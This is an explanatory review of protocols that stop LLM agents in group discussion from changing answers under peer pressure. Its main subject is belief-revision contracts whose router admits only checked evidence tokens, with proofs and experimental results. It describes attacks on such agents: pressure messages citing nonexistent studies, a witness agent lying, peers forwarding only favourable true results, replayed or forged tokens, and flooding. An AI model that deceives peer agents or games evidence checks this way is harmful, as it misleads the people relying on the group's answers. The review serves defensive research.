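Standard probability theory has trouble explaining why. It requires an agent to believe a conclusion at least as strongly as it believes the premises that imply it. The rules of arithmetic imply that 2,491 is not prime, so an agent that fully accepts those rules should have been certain of this from the start. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Easwaran points out that mathematicians are often unsure whether a large number is prime, and that this is not irrational. An agent with no such uncertainty would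 already know every theorem and could not do mathematics.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem of explaining how people can be "learning new things without leaving their armchairs". *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) answers that a program and its input determine the output, but people still have to run the computation to know what it is. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues develop this idea for machine learning. By the usual measures, processing data with fixed rules cannot meaningfully add information. But it can add information for a reader with limited computing power, which is how the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues therefore define information relative to what a reader can compute.

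Language models are limited reasoners of this kind, so a rule that admits only external records would block many good corrections. In Du and colleagues' treasure-chest problem, everything in Agent 2's working followed from the question. A router that accepted only tool results and retrieved passages would have withheld that working from Agent 1, which might then have kept its wrong total.

Reading a peer's argument can save an agent a search it would otherwise have to do by thinking longer, because finding an argument can be far harder than checking it. Checking that 47 and 53 are factors of 2,491 takes one multiplication, but finding them may take many divisions, and the gap becomes enormous for large numbers.

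### Which arguments can become tokens

A defender of evidence rules can reply that a checked derivation can itself be a token. The token would contain the steps, and a program called a proof checker would test whether each step follows from the ones before. A calculator would be enough for the 2,491 example. Ghosh suggests adding a claim type for checked derivations to Proof-Carrying Messages.

A proof is in some ways the best kind of token, because anyone can repeat the check, regardless of who wrote the proof. Easwaran calls this transferability, meaning that an expert can be convinced by the steps alone, without taking anyone's word for how the proof came about. A proof also doesn't go out of date, although its premises might. The router still has to check relevance, since a valid proof about 2,941 is useless for a question about 2,491.

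However, the router can't treat a derivation as another independent observation. If an agent is 80% sure of a premise, a valid proof from it means the agent should be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. Five more proofs from the same premise don't add five more pieces of evidence for the conclusion. The router therefore has to record which premises each proof uses, which a program that only adds up log-odds doesn't do.

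The reply works well for arithmetic, formal mathematics and some claims about code. It leaves out most arguments in law, ethics, history and everyday planning, which depend on analogy, interpretation or judgments about the best explanation. It also leaves out simple observations, such as a peer's remark that a question has two meanings. Easwaran notes that even in mathematics, published proofs are informal and skip steps that experts can fill in.

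Breaking an argument into smaller claims can let a reader check more of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of one AI writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The author defends the code by tracing through it step by step, and the reviewer then disputes a single step. A reader who could not check the whole program may be able to check that step, and a test of it could become a token. This approach depends on the reviewer finding the step that is wrong.

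If a system asked a language model whether the remaining arguments are sound and admitted its verdicts as tokens, peers could again influence the system through persuasion. Suppose the model approves 90% of arguments for true claims and 30% of arguments for false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a peer can privately write ten arguments and send any that passes, and the model's errors are independent, at least one argument will pass for 97% of false claims and nearly all true ones. The ratio then falls to about 1.03. Kraidia and colleagues' finding that best-of-N selection strengthens an adversary suggests that this danger is real. The router would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

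Rules fixed in advance also exclude arguments that the rules themselves are wrong. Khosravi and Huo had a language model write rules from a US regulation on when clinical trials must report their results, then applied the rules to 1,999 registered trials. Seventy conclusions were stronger than an independent tracker supported. The rules had left out certifications that can extend the deadline, and 55 of the 70 conclusions involved such certifications. Even if a peer had correctly pointed out the omission, PRIME could not have acted on it until someone corrected the rules and ran the review again.

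## A protocol that lets only checked evidence change a belief

Checks on evidence determine which records a router may count, but not how far a record should move a belief or what to do when peers send no evidence. Alqithami's Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts, the most explicit protocol of this kind, set rules for both before a discussion starts. Agents may still write anything to one another. The contract restricts only changes to the recorded belief, meaning the probabilities stored for each possible answer.

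### What a contract fixes in advance

Each agent has a published contract with four parts. Triggers are conditions on the incoming messages, and each trigger has an update rule that turns the old belief into a new one. A priority order determines which trigger applies when the messages meet more than one, and a fallback applies when they meet none. Alqithami's running example is a contract for judging whether a news claim is true.

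| Part | Contract for the news claim |
| --- | --- |
| Contradiction trigger | A checked token contradicts the claim: divide the odds on the claim by 4 |
| Support trigger | A checked token supports the claim: multiply the odds by 4 |
| Priority | Contradiction before support |
| Fallback | Mix the belief with 10% of the uniform distribution |

The uniform distribution gives every answer the same probability, so with two answers the fallback moves the belief a tenth of the way towards 0.5.

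Publishing the rules is not enough to prevent conformity, because the rules could permit it. For example, a contract could include the trigger "at least five peers agree". Alqithami therefore calls a contract evidential only if every trigger requires at least one checked token. Both triggers in the news example meet this condition.

Rules written in advance will also miss some kinds of evidence. Alqithami suggests adding a low-priority trigger for checked tokens that fit no other trigger, with a rule that either keeps the belief as it is or lowers confidence in it. Unforeseen evidence is then logged, but it can't change the answer until someone revises the contract.

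### One step of the router

In each round, the router gathers the messages sent to an agent and does the following:

1. It extracts the evidence tokens and discards any that fail its checks.
2. It tests every trigger against the remaining tokens. If none applies, it uses the fallback.
3. Otherwise, it selects the applicable trigger with the highest priority and writes a certificate, which names the trigger and the tokens that satisfy it.
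4. It checks the certificate. If the certificate passes, the router applies the update rule, and if not, it uses the fallback.
5. It logs the inputs, the decision and the new belief.

Suppose the recorded belief in the claim is 0.6, and a peer writes "Everyone agrees it is False." The message carries no token, so the router uses the fallback:

$$0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.5=0.59.$$

The small drop does not depend on the crowd's answer. If the belief had started at 0.4, the same message would have raised it to 0.41, away from that answer.

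In the next round, a peer sends a checked report that contradicts the claim. The contradiction trigger applies, and the router divides the odds by 4:

$$\frac{0.59}{0.59+4\times0.41}\approx0.265.$$

The leading answer is now "false", and the certificate names the report that permitted the change.

To pass the check, a certificate must cite at least one valid token from the current round, and the cited tokens must satisfy the trigger by themselves. The trigger must also hold for everything that arrived, and no higher-priority trigger may apply. Checking everything that arrived matters for a trigger such as "there is a supporting token and no contradicting one", because a certificate that cited only the supporting token would satisfy the trigger by itself even if a contradicting token had arrived in the same round.

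If the router is faithful and has a suitable fallback, every change in the leading answer has such a certificate. The certificate shows which rule allowed the change, but it may leave out part of the cause, because an update rule can also use tokens that the certificate doesn't cite. To recompute a belief, an auditor needs the starting belief, the contract, every checked token and the router's decisions, including its rejections.

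A router that sometimes fails to recognise good evidence is slow but safe in one respect, because it uses the fallback whenever it misses a token. If it misses the token half the time at random and the token keeps arriving, acceptance takes two rounds on average.

### Why the router holds the belief

Alqithami's guarantees about recorded probabilities need one of two designs. The agent can attach a mathematical proof that it applied the update rule correctly, or the router can store the belief and do the calculation itself, which is the default. If the agent kept the belief and the router checked only that it cited evidence for a change, the agent could cite the genuine report and lower its belief to 0.01 instead of 0.265, and the router would accept the change.

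A model's own probabilities can also move when no new evidence has arrived. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes three agents in a ring that chose among diagnoses, including COVID and the common cold. In each round, each agent saw the question, its own previous answer and one neighbour's previous answer. The probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose above the highest value any agent had started with. Averaging can't explain this, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The rise was helpful here, but agents could presumably become more confident in a wrong answer in the same way.

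Models can be poor at applying written rules too. Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a related protocol in which several models read the same report and a single authorised role writes the shared record. When they asked a language model to apply the decision policy to that record, it chose the exact action the policy required in 24.2% of cases. Running the policy as code gave 100%, as expected, because the answer key came from the same policy. The model's low score is still a good reason to leave the calculation to code. The protocol also blocked all 72 attempts by other roles to write outside their authority.

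A drawback of holding the belief in the router is that the record can differ from what the agent says. The router may store 0.59 for the claim while the agent, persuaded by the crowd, tells everyone that it is false. The contract helps only if later decisions use the router's record instead of the agent's words.

### What messages without evidence cannot do

The main guarantee is that social-only messages can neither change the leading answer nor raise confidence in it. The proof is short. Suppose there are *K* possible answers, *p*ₖ is the recorded probability of answer *k*, and the fallback mixes in a share *λ* of the uniform distribution, with *λ* at least 0 and below 1. The new probability is

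$$p'_k=(1-\lambda)p_k+\frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

To see that the leading answer stays the same, compare any two answers *j* and *k*:

$$p'_j-p'_k=(1-\lambda)(p_j-p_k).$$

The uniform part cancels. Since 1 − *λ* is positive, an answer that was ahead stays ahead, and a tie stays a tie.

Now let *m* be the highest probability, which is how the contract measures confidence. It becomes

$$m'=m-\lambda\left(m-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

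The probabilities of *K* answers add up to 1, which means the largest is at least 1/*K*. The amount subtracted is never negative, so confidence can't rise.

Under an evidential contract, the router must use the fallback in any round without checked tokens, so the argument applies to every such round, regardless of how many rounds there are or how many peers write. After ten such rounds, a belief of 0.6 would fade to about 0.535. If all agents have these contracts, discussion can't lead a group to a confident wrong answer that it did not already hold. But a group that starts out wrong stays wrong, because the guarantee blocks helpful and harmful persuasion equally.

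Alqithami also shows that a fallback needs these properties, because if it could change the leading answer after even one social-only message, peer pressure would have succeeded. Requiring evidence for the triggers is sufficient but not necessary. A contract whose only trigger always applies, and whose rule only mixes in the uniform distribution, would be just as resistant to pressure, though it could never learn from evidence.

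Mixing in the uniform distribution is a policy choice that Bayes' rule doesn't require. A message with no evidential value has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the belief unchanged. This corresponds to *λ* = 0, which the proof allows. With a larger *λ*, confidence fades when no evidence arrives, which may be sensible if someone has to notice that a question is still open.

Fading can change the effect of later evidence, though. Suppose two supporting tokens arrive in separate rounds and raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.96. A contradicting token would lower it to 0.857, leaving "true" in the lead. But if five rounds without evidence pass first, the belief fades to about 0.77, and the same token lowers it to about 0.46, so "true" loses the lead. Peers can't speed up the fading by sending more messages in a round, because the fallback has the same effect however many they send. But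 they could add to it by dragging out the discussion.

### When wording and sender make no difference

Alqithami's theorem on persuasion compares two sets of messages that contain the same checked tokens. If the starting belief is the same, the new belief is the same too, whatever the messages' wording, senders, confidence or claims about a majority. The theorem needs three conditions:

- The triggers, update rules and fallback depend only on the old belief, the checked tokens and a fixed public context, such as the current time.
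- The choice of tokens for the certificate, and the router's decision to accept it, ignore everything else in the messages.
- The router calculates the new belief, or verifies the calculation.

The proof follows the router's steps. The same tokens satisfy the same triggers, so the priority order selects the same trigger. This produces the same certificate and the same router decision, so the same rule is applied to the same starting belief. The result is better understood as a specification for a router unaffected by rhetoric, and it gives little evidence about how language models behave.

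A protocol can require evidence and still fail these conditions. Alqithami's counterexample is a trigger that requires a valid token from one particular sender. Suppose its rule multiplies the odds by 4. If the named sender forwards a supporting report, a belief of 0.6 rises to 0.857. If anyone else forwards the identical report, the trigger doesn't apply and the belief falls to 0.59. The contract is still evidential because the trigger needs a token, but the sender's identity has changed the result. A sender's reliability can still affect the belief if a checked record of it arrives as a token.

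The theorem extends to a whole discussion. If every agent receives the same tokens in the same rounds in two runs, all the recorded beliefs match throughout. The network's layout therefore affects recorded beliefs only by changing which tokens reach which agents, and when. If agents forward every token they have to all their neighbours in each round, a token takes as many rounds to get from one agent to another as there are links on the shortest path between the two agents. That is at most ten rounds in a ring of 20 agents with links in both directions, and one round if every agent has a direct link to every other. No method that moves tokens one link per round can be faster.

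Under a contract, a cluster of agents can pass evidence along quickly but can't create any. In the networks that Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated, by contrast, clusters spread a claim by repeating it to one another.

### How timing and batching still change the belief

That result depends on the condition "in the same rounds", because the same tokens can lead to different beliefs if they arrive at different times. The next table applies the rules for the news claim to several schedules, starting each time from 0.6. Alqithami's paper gives the 0.265 in the first row, and the other figures are calculations from the example's numbers. The last column uses a rule that recomputes the belief from all the distinct tokens received so far.

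| What arrives | Example's rules | Recomputed from all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social-only message, then a contradiction | 0.265 | 0.273 |
| Contradiction, then a social-only message | 0.295 | 0.273 |
| Support and contradiction in one round | 0.273 | 0.600 |
| Support and contradiction in separate rounds | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Two independent contradictions in one round | 0.273 | 0.086 |
| Two independent contradictions in separate rounds | 0.086 | 0.086 |
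| One contradiction, delivered again a round later | 0.086 | 0.273 |

The social-only message matters because the fallback moves the agent's current belief towards 0.5. Before the contradiction, this slightly weakens the agent's starting belief. Afterwards, it reverses part of the change caused by the evidence.

Because the contradiction trigger takes priority, the result depends on whether support and contradiction arrive in the same round. If they do, only the contradiction trigger fires, and the router never counts the support. If they arrive in separate rounds, each trigger fires once, and the two cancel. An agent's belief could therefore end up at 0.273 or 0.6 depending on whether one message was delayed.

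The results are worse for two contradictions, because a trigger checks only whether a suitable token exists. The example's rules can therefore give more weight to a copy than to real corroboration, since a single report that arrives twice counts twice, while two independent reports that arrive together count only once. If agents forwarded all their tokens in every round, one report would keep lowering the belief. Alqithami notes that an age limit on tokens doesn't remove this danger. The router has to detect repeats, keep a list of tokens it has already used, or apply an update rule that repeats don't affect.

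### Computing the belief from all the evidence

Alqithami's paper also describes contracts in which the belief is always a fixed function of the tokens admitted so far. Two runs that admit the same set then end with the same belief, regardless of the order, wording or network, because the function has the same input. For the news claim, the earlier sum over distinct items becomes

$$L=L_0+\ln 4\,(s-c),$$

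where *L*₀ is the starting log-odds, *s* is the number of distinct supporting tokens and *c* is the number of distinct contradicting ones. This formula produces the last column of the table. It gives one answer for a contradiction with or without empty rounds, and one answer for support and contradiction together or apart.

A router can satisfy the theorem and still admit too few tokens. Alqithami defines the admitted tokens as those that justify an update, which may leave out some that passed the checks. When support and contradiction arrive together, the certificate cites only the contradiction. If the router stores only that token, the belief ends at 0.273, whereas if the two arrive separately, the router stores both and the belief returns to 0.6. The theorem still holds because the admitted sets differ, but the final belief again depends on how the tokens are batched. The router should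 store every distinct token that passes its checks, whether or not a certificate cites it.

The fallback must also depend only on the set of tokens received, not on their order. One of Alqithami's simulations recomputes beliefs from the starting point when one side has enough tokens and more than the other, but mixes 10% of the uniform distribution into the current belief when the sides are tied. If an agent starts at 0.6 and needs only one token to act, its belief after the first tied round is 0.295 if a contradicting token arrives before a supporting one, 0.821 if the order is reversed, and 0.59 if both arrive at once. The simulation had five tokens, so ties could occur only before all of them had arrived, but a system with an even number of tokens could stay tied.

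If an agent computes its belief from the whole set of observations, the belief cannot fade with each round that brings no new evidence, though the function that computes it can still discount each observation by its age.

The function can still give some evidence priority. For a decision about releasing software, one failed safety test might reasonably outweigh any number of passed ones, so the function can keep the belief below 0.1 whenever the set contains a failed test. The result then doesn't depend on whether the failure arrived first, last or alongside a pass. The formula above treats each token as independent evidence of equal strength, so tokens with shared errors need the joint weighting that Shao and colleagues examined.

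### Conflicts that a single number hides

Recomputing from all the tokens gives 0.6 both when no evidence has arrived and when one token supports the claim and another contradicts it. A person would usually want to know which case applies, because conflicting reports suggest that a source is wrong.

Shan and colleagues record "unknown" and "conflicting" as separate values. In one of their cases, three models read a report about a software flaw and recorded whether attackers were known to be exploiting it. Two wrote "confirmed" and one wrote "unknown". A majority vote would record "confirmed", and the policy would then require an immediate patch. Their preferred rule records "conflicting" whenever the models disagree. A program then tries every value the disputed field could have and acts only if the policy gives the same action each time. In this case it found three possible actions and did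 not choose one, which was correct according to the benchmark.

They compared ways of merging the same recorded answers in 36 cases, 12 of which called for no decision. When the last message replaced the others, the system wrongly acted in two to four of those 12, depending only on which model's answer arrived last. Majority voting wrongly acted in one, and recording disagreement as conflict led to no wrong actions. However, the conflict rule reached a decision in only 17 of the 24 cases that called for one, compared with 20 for majority voting. With so few cases, the difference between one mistake and none means little, but arrival order clearly affected the results.

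A merge rule can be unsafe even if it gives the same result regardless of the order of the answers. Shan and colleagues describe one that lets a single definite answer override any number of "unknown" answers, so one overconfident model can make a doubtful case look settled.

### Limiting a change that a model proposes

Like Alqithami, Li and colleagues aim to store beliefs outside the model and record what changed them. The main difference is that in their proposal for auditable belief updates, a language model suggests each change and a program then decides how much of it to allow.

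Each stored belief has a strength, an uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating of its sources' reliability and a score for how open it is to manipulation. When a message arrives, the model extracts the claim, the evidence and a suggested change. The program traces the sources to their origins and checks whether the evidence supports the claim. It can then accept the change, reduce it, hold it for further checks or reject it. The largest change it allows is

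$$B=\eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r),$$

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* measures signs of pressure in the message, and *η* sets the overall scale. The first three run from 0 to 1. Evidence below a minimum quality permits no change.

Suppose *η* is 1, *Q* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.25, and a model proposes lowering a belief from 0.6 to 0.27. If the message shows no signs of pressure, the limit on the change is 0.6 and the full change goes through. If *r* is 0.75 because the message is urgent and appeals to authority, the limit is 0.15 and the belief falls only to 0.45.

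The same evidence therefore has less effect when it comes in a pushy message, and a contract that meets the conditions of Alqithami's theorem would not allow this. Discounting pushy messages could make manipulation less effective, but true warnings are often urgent too. The treatment of uncertainty also seems backwards. The limit is smallest when the agent is least sure, but under Bayes' rule, evidence of fixed strength shifts a probability most when that probability is near 0.5.

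The designs also treat agreement differently. Under a contract, six honest, independent votes have no effect unless they arrive as tokens. Li and colleagues let the group's view influence a belief, but reduce that influence when sources depend on one another, have weak evidence or seem to be coordinating. This could recover useful information that a contract discards, but it requires a good estimate of how independent the sources are, because even a small chance of copying can make matching votes much weaker evidence.

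To handle repeated reports, their system treats sources with a common origin as dependent. It also compares the total change in a belief with the total evidence for it, so that many small updates can't add up to more than the evidence supports. A contract router could trace origins in the same way to recognise a forwarded report and leave the belief at 0.273.

Li and colleagues tested these checks in four-round exchanges with a GPT-4o-mini agent. The attacks included repeated persuasion from one origin, several sources with a hidden common origin, and a trusted source that gradually changed the meaning of a claim.

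| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 | Legitimate changes blocked, out of 219 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier based on source information | 20 | 10 |
| Their system without the two checks | 74 | 0 |
| Their full system | 0 | 0 |

The legitimate changes included corrections from trusted sources, so the full system didn't succeed by refusing every change. The two checks mattered, but the researchers removed them together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The test also used only the kinds of attacks that the checks target. In a different test, with 400 attacks through tools and stored notes, a simple list of trusted tools did as well as the full system. Both stopped every attack without blocking any safe tools.

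Their scoring approach works less well when there is no chain of sources to trace. On 1,013 attempts to draw deceptive answers from an image-reading model, a fixed version of the rule cut the share of unsafe answers from 67.9% to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of harmless ones. A language model acting as the judge let through only 3.7% but blocked 25.1% of harmless answers. When the researchers chose a threshold that blocked at most 1% of harmless answers in a calibration set, the rule stopped no unsafe answers.

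## How evidence checks fail, and what tests of them show

The contract's main guarantees concern rounds when no evidence arrives. Once an evidence token arrives, the recorded belief can be wrong because the token is false, because a program incorrectly determines what it supports, or because someone withheld other evidence. Alqithami tested the protocol with and without evidence, in simulations and with language models.

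### Discussions without evidence

In the first simulation, 20 agents with no evidence discussed a question with two possible answers for ten rounds. Each agent was equally likely to start by favouring the right answer or the wrong one. In the comparison groups, agents moved towards their neighbours' average belief and then squared their odds, which made them more confident in whichever answer they favoured. The table shows how often, in 500 runs per network, all 20 agents ended up at least 90% sure of the wrong answer.

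| Network | Comparison groups | Groups with contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random (each pair linked with 30% probability) | 25.6% | 0% |
| Complete (every pair linked) | 48.8% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the contract's rules, which don't let confidence rise without tokens. Contracts did not make the agents more accurate. The agents' starting beliefs contained no information about the truth, so on average they were right about half the time with or without contracts. Alqithami also built growing confidence into the comparison groups, so 48.8% is not an estimate of how often real agents talk themselves into an error.

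Some of the other simulations only confirm that the code does what the proofs require. For example, 2,000 pairs of messages with the same tokens but different senders and wording produced identical updates, as they must when the code ignores both.

A test with real model outputs used 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark for peer pressure. GPT-4o answered 72.4% correctly alone, 67.8% after reading its peers' messages, and 69.8% when it also reflected on its answer. None of the peers' messages carried a token, so applying the contract meant keeping every first answer, for an accuracy of 72.4%. Compared with the answers after reflection, this blocked 327 harmful revisions, 249 beneficial ones and 121 changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher because the contract blocked 78 more harmful revisions than beneficial ones. It would have been lower if the peers had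 corrected more errors than they caused.

### Scientific claims under pressure

The most informative test used 200 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether the literature supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information. It answered first alone, then again after reading messages that argued against its first answer, so the messages were wrong whenever that answer was right. The messages came in a terse, fluent or prestigious style, or as a set of three posing as a majority.

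In other runs, Qwen also read up to 16 passages from a search of 5,183 abstracts. A separate, smaller model (the checker) judged whether each passage supported or contradicted the claim, and gave no verdict when it was unsure. Qwen gave a new answer after reading both the passages and the majority's answer. The full check accepted this new answer only if the checker agreed with it, the answer cited the document behind the checker's verdict, and the passage was unaltered, current and attached to the right claim. Otherwise, it kept Qwen's first answer.

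| What determined the answer | Accuracy | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 49.0% | | |
| Terse pressure | 23.0% | 87 | 35 |
| Fluent pressure | 23.0% | 90 | 38 |
| Prestigious pressure | 22.5% | 89 | 36 |
| Majority pressure | 23.5% | 89 | 38 |
| Passages, no pressure | 61.5% | 20 | 45 |
| Passages and majority pressure | 33.5% | 70 | 39 |
| Same, if the answer cites any retrieved document | 33.5% | 69 | 38 |
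| Checker's verdict, or the first answer if it had none | 50.0% | 26 | 28 |
| Full check | 53.0% | 12 | 20 |
| Full check, but with the majority-pressure answer as fallback | 29.5% | 81 | 42 |

The model gave up about nine in ten of its 98 correct answers under each style of pressure. Some messages mentioned studies that don't exist or that nobody could check, although the instructions had asked for no evidence, so the drop isn't due to tone alone.

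Requiring a citation did little to screen out wrong answers. The rule accepted 196 of the 200 pressured answers, and 132 of those were wrong. The full check was far more selective and cut harmful revisions from 70 to 12.

It is unclear whether the full check improved on the model's first answers. It corrected 20 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight. If each of those 32 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the check could make accuracy slightly worse or substantially better.

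The model did better with passages and no pressure than with the full check, for three reasons. It could read the passages without anyone arguing against its first answer. It could act on any passage it understood, while the full check accepted only 51 answers and kept the first answer for the other 149 claims. The full check could also never change an answer to "not enough information", the right label for 77 claims, because a checker that reaches no verdict produces no token.

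A developer could reproduce the 61.5% condition by withholding every message without attached evidence and letting the agent read the passages itself. In this test, that would have worked better than the contract. It would also discard useful arguments that can't become tokens, but those can't change the recorded answer under the contract either.

Most of the protection came from keeping the model's first answer when there was no accepted evidence, as the variant that scored 29.5% shows. It accepted the same 51 answers as the full check, but for the other 149 claims it used the answer the model gave under majority pressure instead of its first answer. Correct answers on those 149 claims fell from 75 to 28, a loss of 47. On the 51 accepted claims, the full check was right 31 times and the first answers 23 times, so checking evidence added eight correct answers.

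### Wrong judgments of what a passage supports

Alqithami proves that when a recorded belief starts out right and turns wrong, at least one of these has happened:

- The router calculated the update incorrectly.
- It accepted a certificate that should have failed.
- A token was out of date or belonged to another task.
- A token pointed to a wrong answer.
- The update rule turned good tokens into a wrong answer.

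In the SciFact test, the main problem was tokens that pointed to wrong answers. The search found at least one relevant abstract for 91% of the claims that had any, but the checker's verdicts were right only half the time. Alqithami had looked for a setting that made the verdicts right at least 80% of the time on training claims, but none did, and the one he chose reached 56%.

A better checker might change the result. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that these checkers usually learn from pairs of single sentences and do worse when the evidence is spread over several. It also cites one that Košprdić and colleagues trained specifically on SciFact claims, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of 88%. They used their own processed version of the data, so that score isn't directly comparable with Alqithami's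 result.

Checkers can be too strict, or so lenient that they accept a source just because it is on the right topic. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a source was relevant to a claim but didn't support it, because one used "finite" where the other used "infinite". Model judges in that study disagreed about relevance most often when a source covered the right topic but got the facts wrong.

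*Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can verify claims made in peer reviews, found that checks can also be too strict. In 83 of 150 errors that the researchers inspected, the model had the right passage but didn't mark the claim as supported because the passage didn't repeat one small detail, such as an exact count. In another 54, the search had missed the passage. Lowering the checker's threshold would recover some of the 83, but the checker would also accept more sources that are on topic without supporting the claim.

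### Peers that steer the search

The contract's proofs take the available tokens as given. In practice, agents choose what to search for, and their peers' messages can influence that choice. A biased search may return only authentic, correctly labelled passages and still miss the evidence against the peers' view.

Alqithami tested this by letting Qwen2.5-7B write its search query after reading the majority's messages. All 200 queries changed, as did many of the retrieved documents. But the new searches found a relevant abstract about as often as before, and the full check scored 52.0% instead of 53.0%. Steering did little damage here, perhaps because an abstract that contradicts a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it.

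The effect can be much larger. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents questions about fictional people and a small set of documents to search. In one version, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell from the version without a guess. Counter-evidence here means a document that supports the correct answer.

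| Model | Accuracy | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT models often failed to find the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable effect. The guess came from a user, and models may treat guesses from peers differently. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that typed the guessed name would mostly get documents that mention it. A search engine that matches meaning might be harder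 to steer.

Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. The rate at which Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence then rose by 22.5 points, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although its rate of opening counter-evidence hardly changed, while MiniMax M2.5's rate rose by 7.0 points and its accuracy fell by 10.5. Rules that require a search for counter-evidence could therefore fix retrieval and still leave the agent with the wrong answer. Alqithami suggests adding such rules to a contract, with a log of every required query and its results, but has not tested the idea.

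### Evidence that someone leaves out

A peer can mislead a router with genuine results by forwarding only those that support a false claim. Suppose a peer runs ten independent tests of a false claim, each right 80% of the time. Typically, eight contradict the claim and two support it. If the peer forwards only those two, the news contract's rule, recomputed from all the tokens, multiplies the odds by 4 for each one, and a belief of 0.6 rises to 0.96. All ten results together would have lowered it below 0.001.

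The two tokens pass every check in the contract, but it is a mistake to treat them as the only tests. With ten attempts, a peer will get at least two supporting results 62% of the time even if the claim is false, and almost always if it is true. If the router accounted for the peer forwarding exactly two whenever it could, the tokens would multiply the odds by only 1.6, and the belief would rise to 0.71. To calculate this, the router needs a record of every test, such as a log that the testing tool keeps.

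In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that selected items, each true on its own, could lead agents from many model families to false conclusions.

Agents can leave out evidence without bad intent. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four GPT-4.1 agents shared seven facts, and each also had one crucial fact that the others lacked. Agents did well when they had all the facts, but when the crucial facts were split up, the discussion kept returning to what everyone already knew. A contract can't fix this, because it only filters the evidence that agents send.

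How much harm an omission does depends on whether another agent has the missing evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents that had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, but two agents in every group had seen the last one. When everyone was honest, a majority of the agents other than one designated witness reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When that witness lied, a majority of the others did so in only 14.2%.

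With GPT-5.5, the researchers also removed the designated witness before the discussion. When the witness left without testifying, the other agents still reached a correct majority in 77.5% of runs. When it left after giving false testimony, they did so in about 31%, and honest agents kept repeating the false account. False evidence was therefore much more harmful than missing evidence here, but only because a second witness had seen the same move.

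### Old, repeated and forged tokens

Replay means sending a genuine token again outside its proper time or task. An age limit and a task label stop most replays if nobody can alter either one. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this attack without tokens, in which the lying witness presented a true but outdated report as the latest one. The groups recovered from this more easily than from an invented move. A signed observation time would immediately show that the report was outdated.

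Recognising repeated copies of a report is not enough if the first copy is already too persuasive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested model judges on news reports about invented people, some true within the fiction and some false. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so further copies could add little. The judges accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so they barely distinguished between them.

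Evidence checks also assume that only the named tool or source could have produced a token, and forgery breaks this assumption. If someone obtains a signing key or controls the program that checks signatures, the router will accept fabricated results as genuine. The damage depends on the update rule. Under the news contract, one forged contradiction lowers a belief of 0.9 to about 0.69, which leaves the leading answer unchanged, but several forged tokens that appear to be separate observations would change it.

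Alqithami altered 108 SciFact tokens in three ways, changing the passage, the task or the date. The full check rejected all of them, and switching off the relevant check let all of them through. This confirms that the checks catch simple changes, but it does not test forgery. The tokens carried a hash, a short code calculated from the text, with no secret key, so anyone able to replace a passage could also calculate the matching code.

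An attacker can also send so many genuine but irrelevant tokens that the router runs out of time. In Alqithami's simulation, a router looking for one useful token among 100 needs about 50 checks on average if the order is random, but all 100 if the useful token comes last. If the router reaches a per-round limit on checks before finding that token, it uses the fallback and misses real evidence. The attack can keep an existing false belief in place, but it can't create a new one.

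### Several checkers with the same blind spot

To make one compromised checker less dangerous, a router can require several to sign a token. Suppose it needs three of five signatures, and each checker has an independent 10% chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that the attacker controls at least three is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{5-j}=0.0081+0.00045+0.00001\approx0.9\%.$$

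This is an upper limit on the risk of a false token getting through, if honest checkers never sign a false claim. The limit fails if the checkers share a source. If all five checkers are honest but consult the same database, and it has a 10% chance of containing a false entry that they all believe, the risk is at least 10%, however many signatures the router requires.

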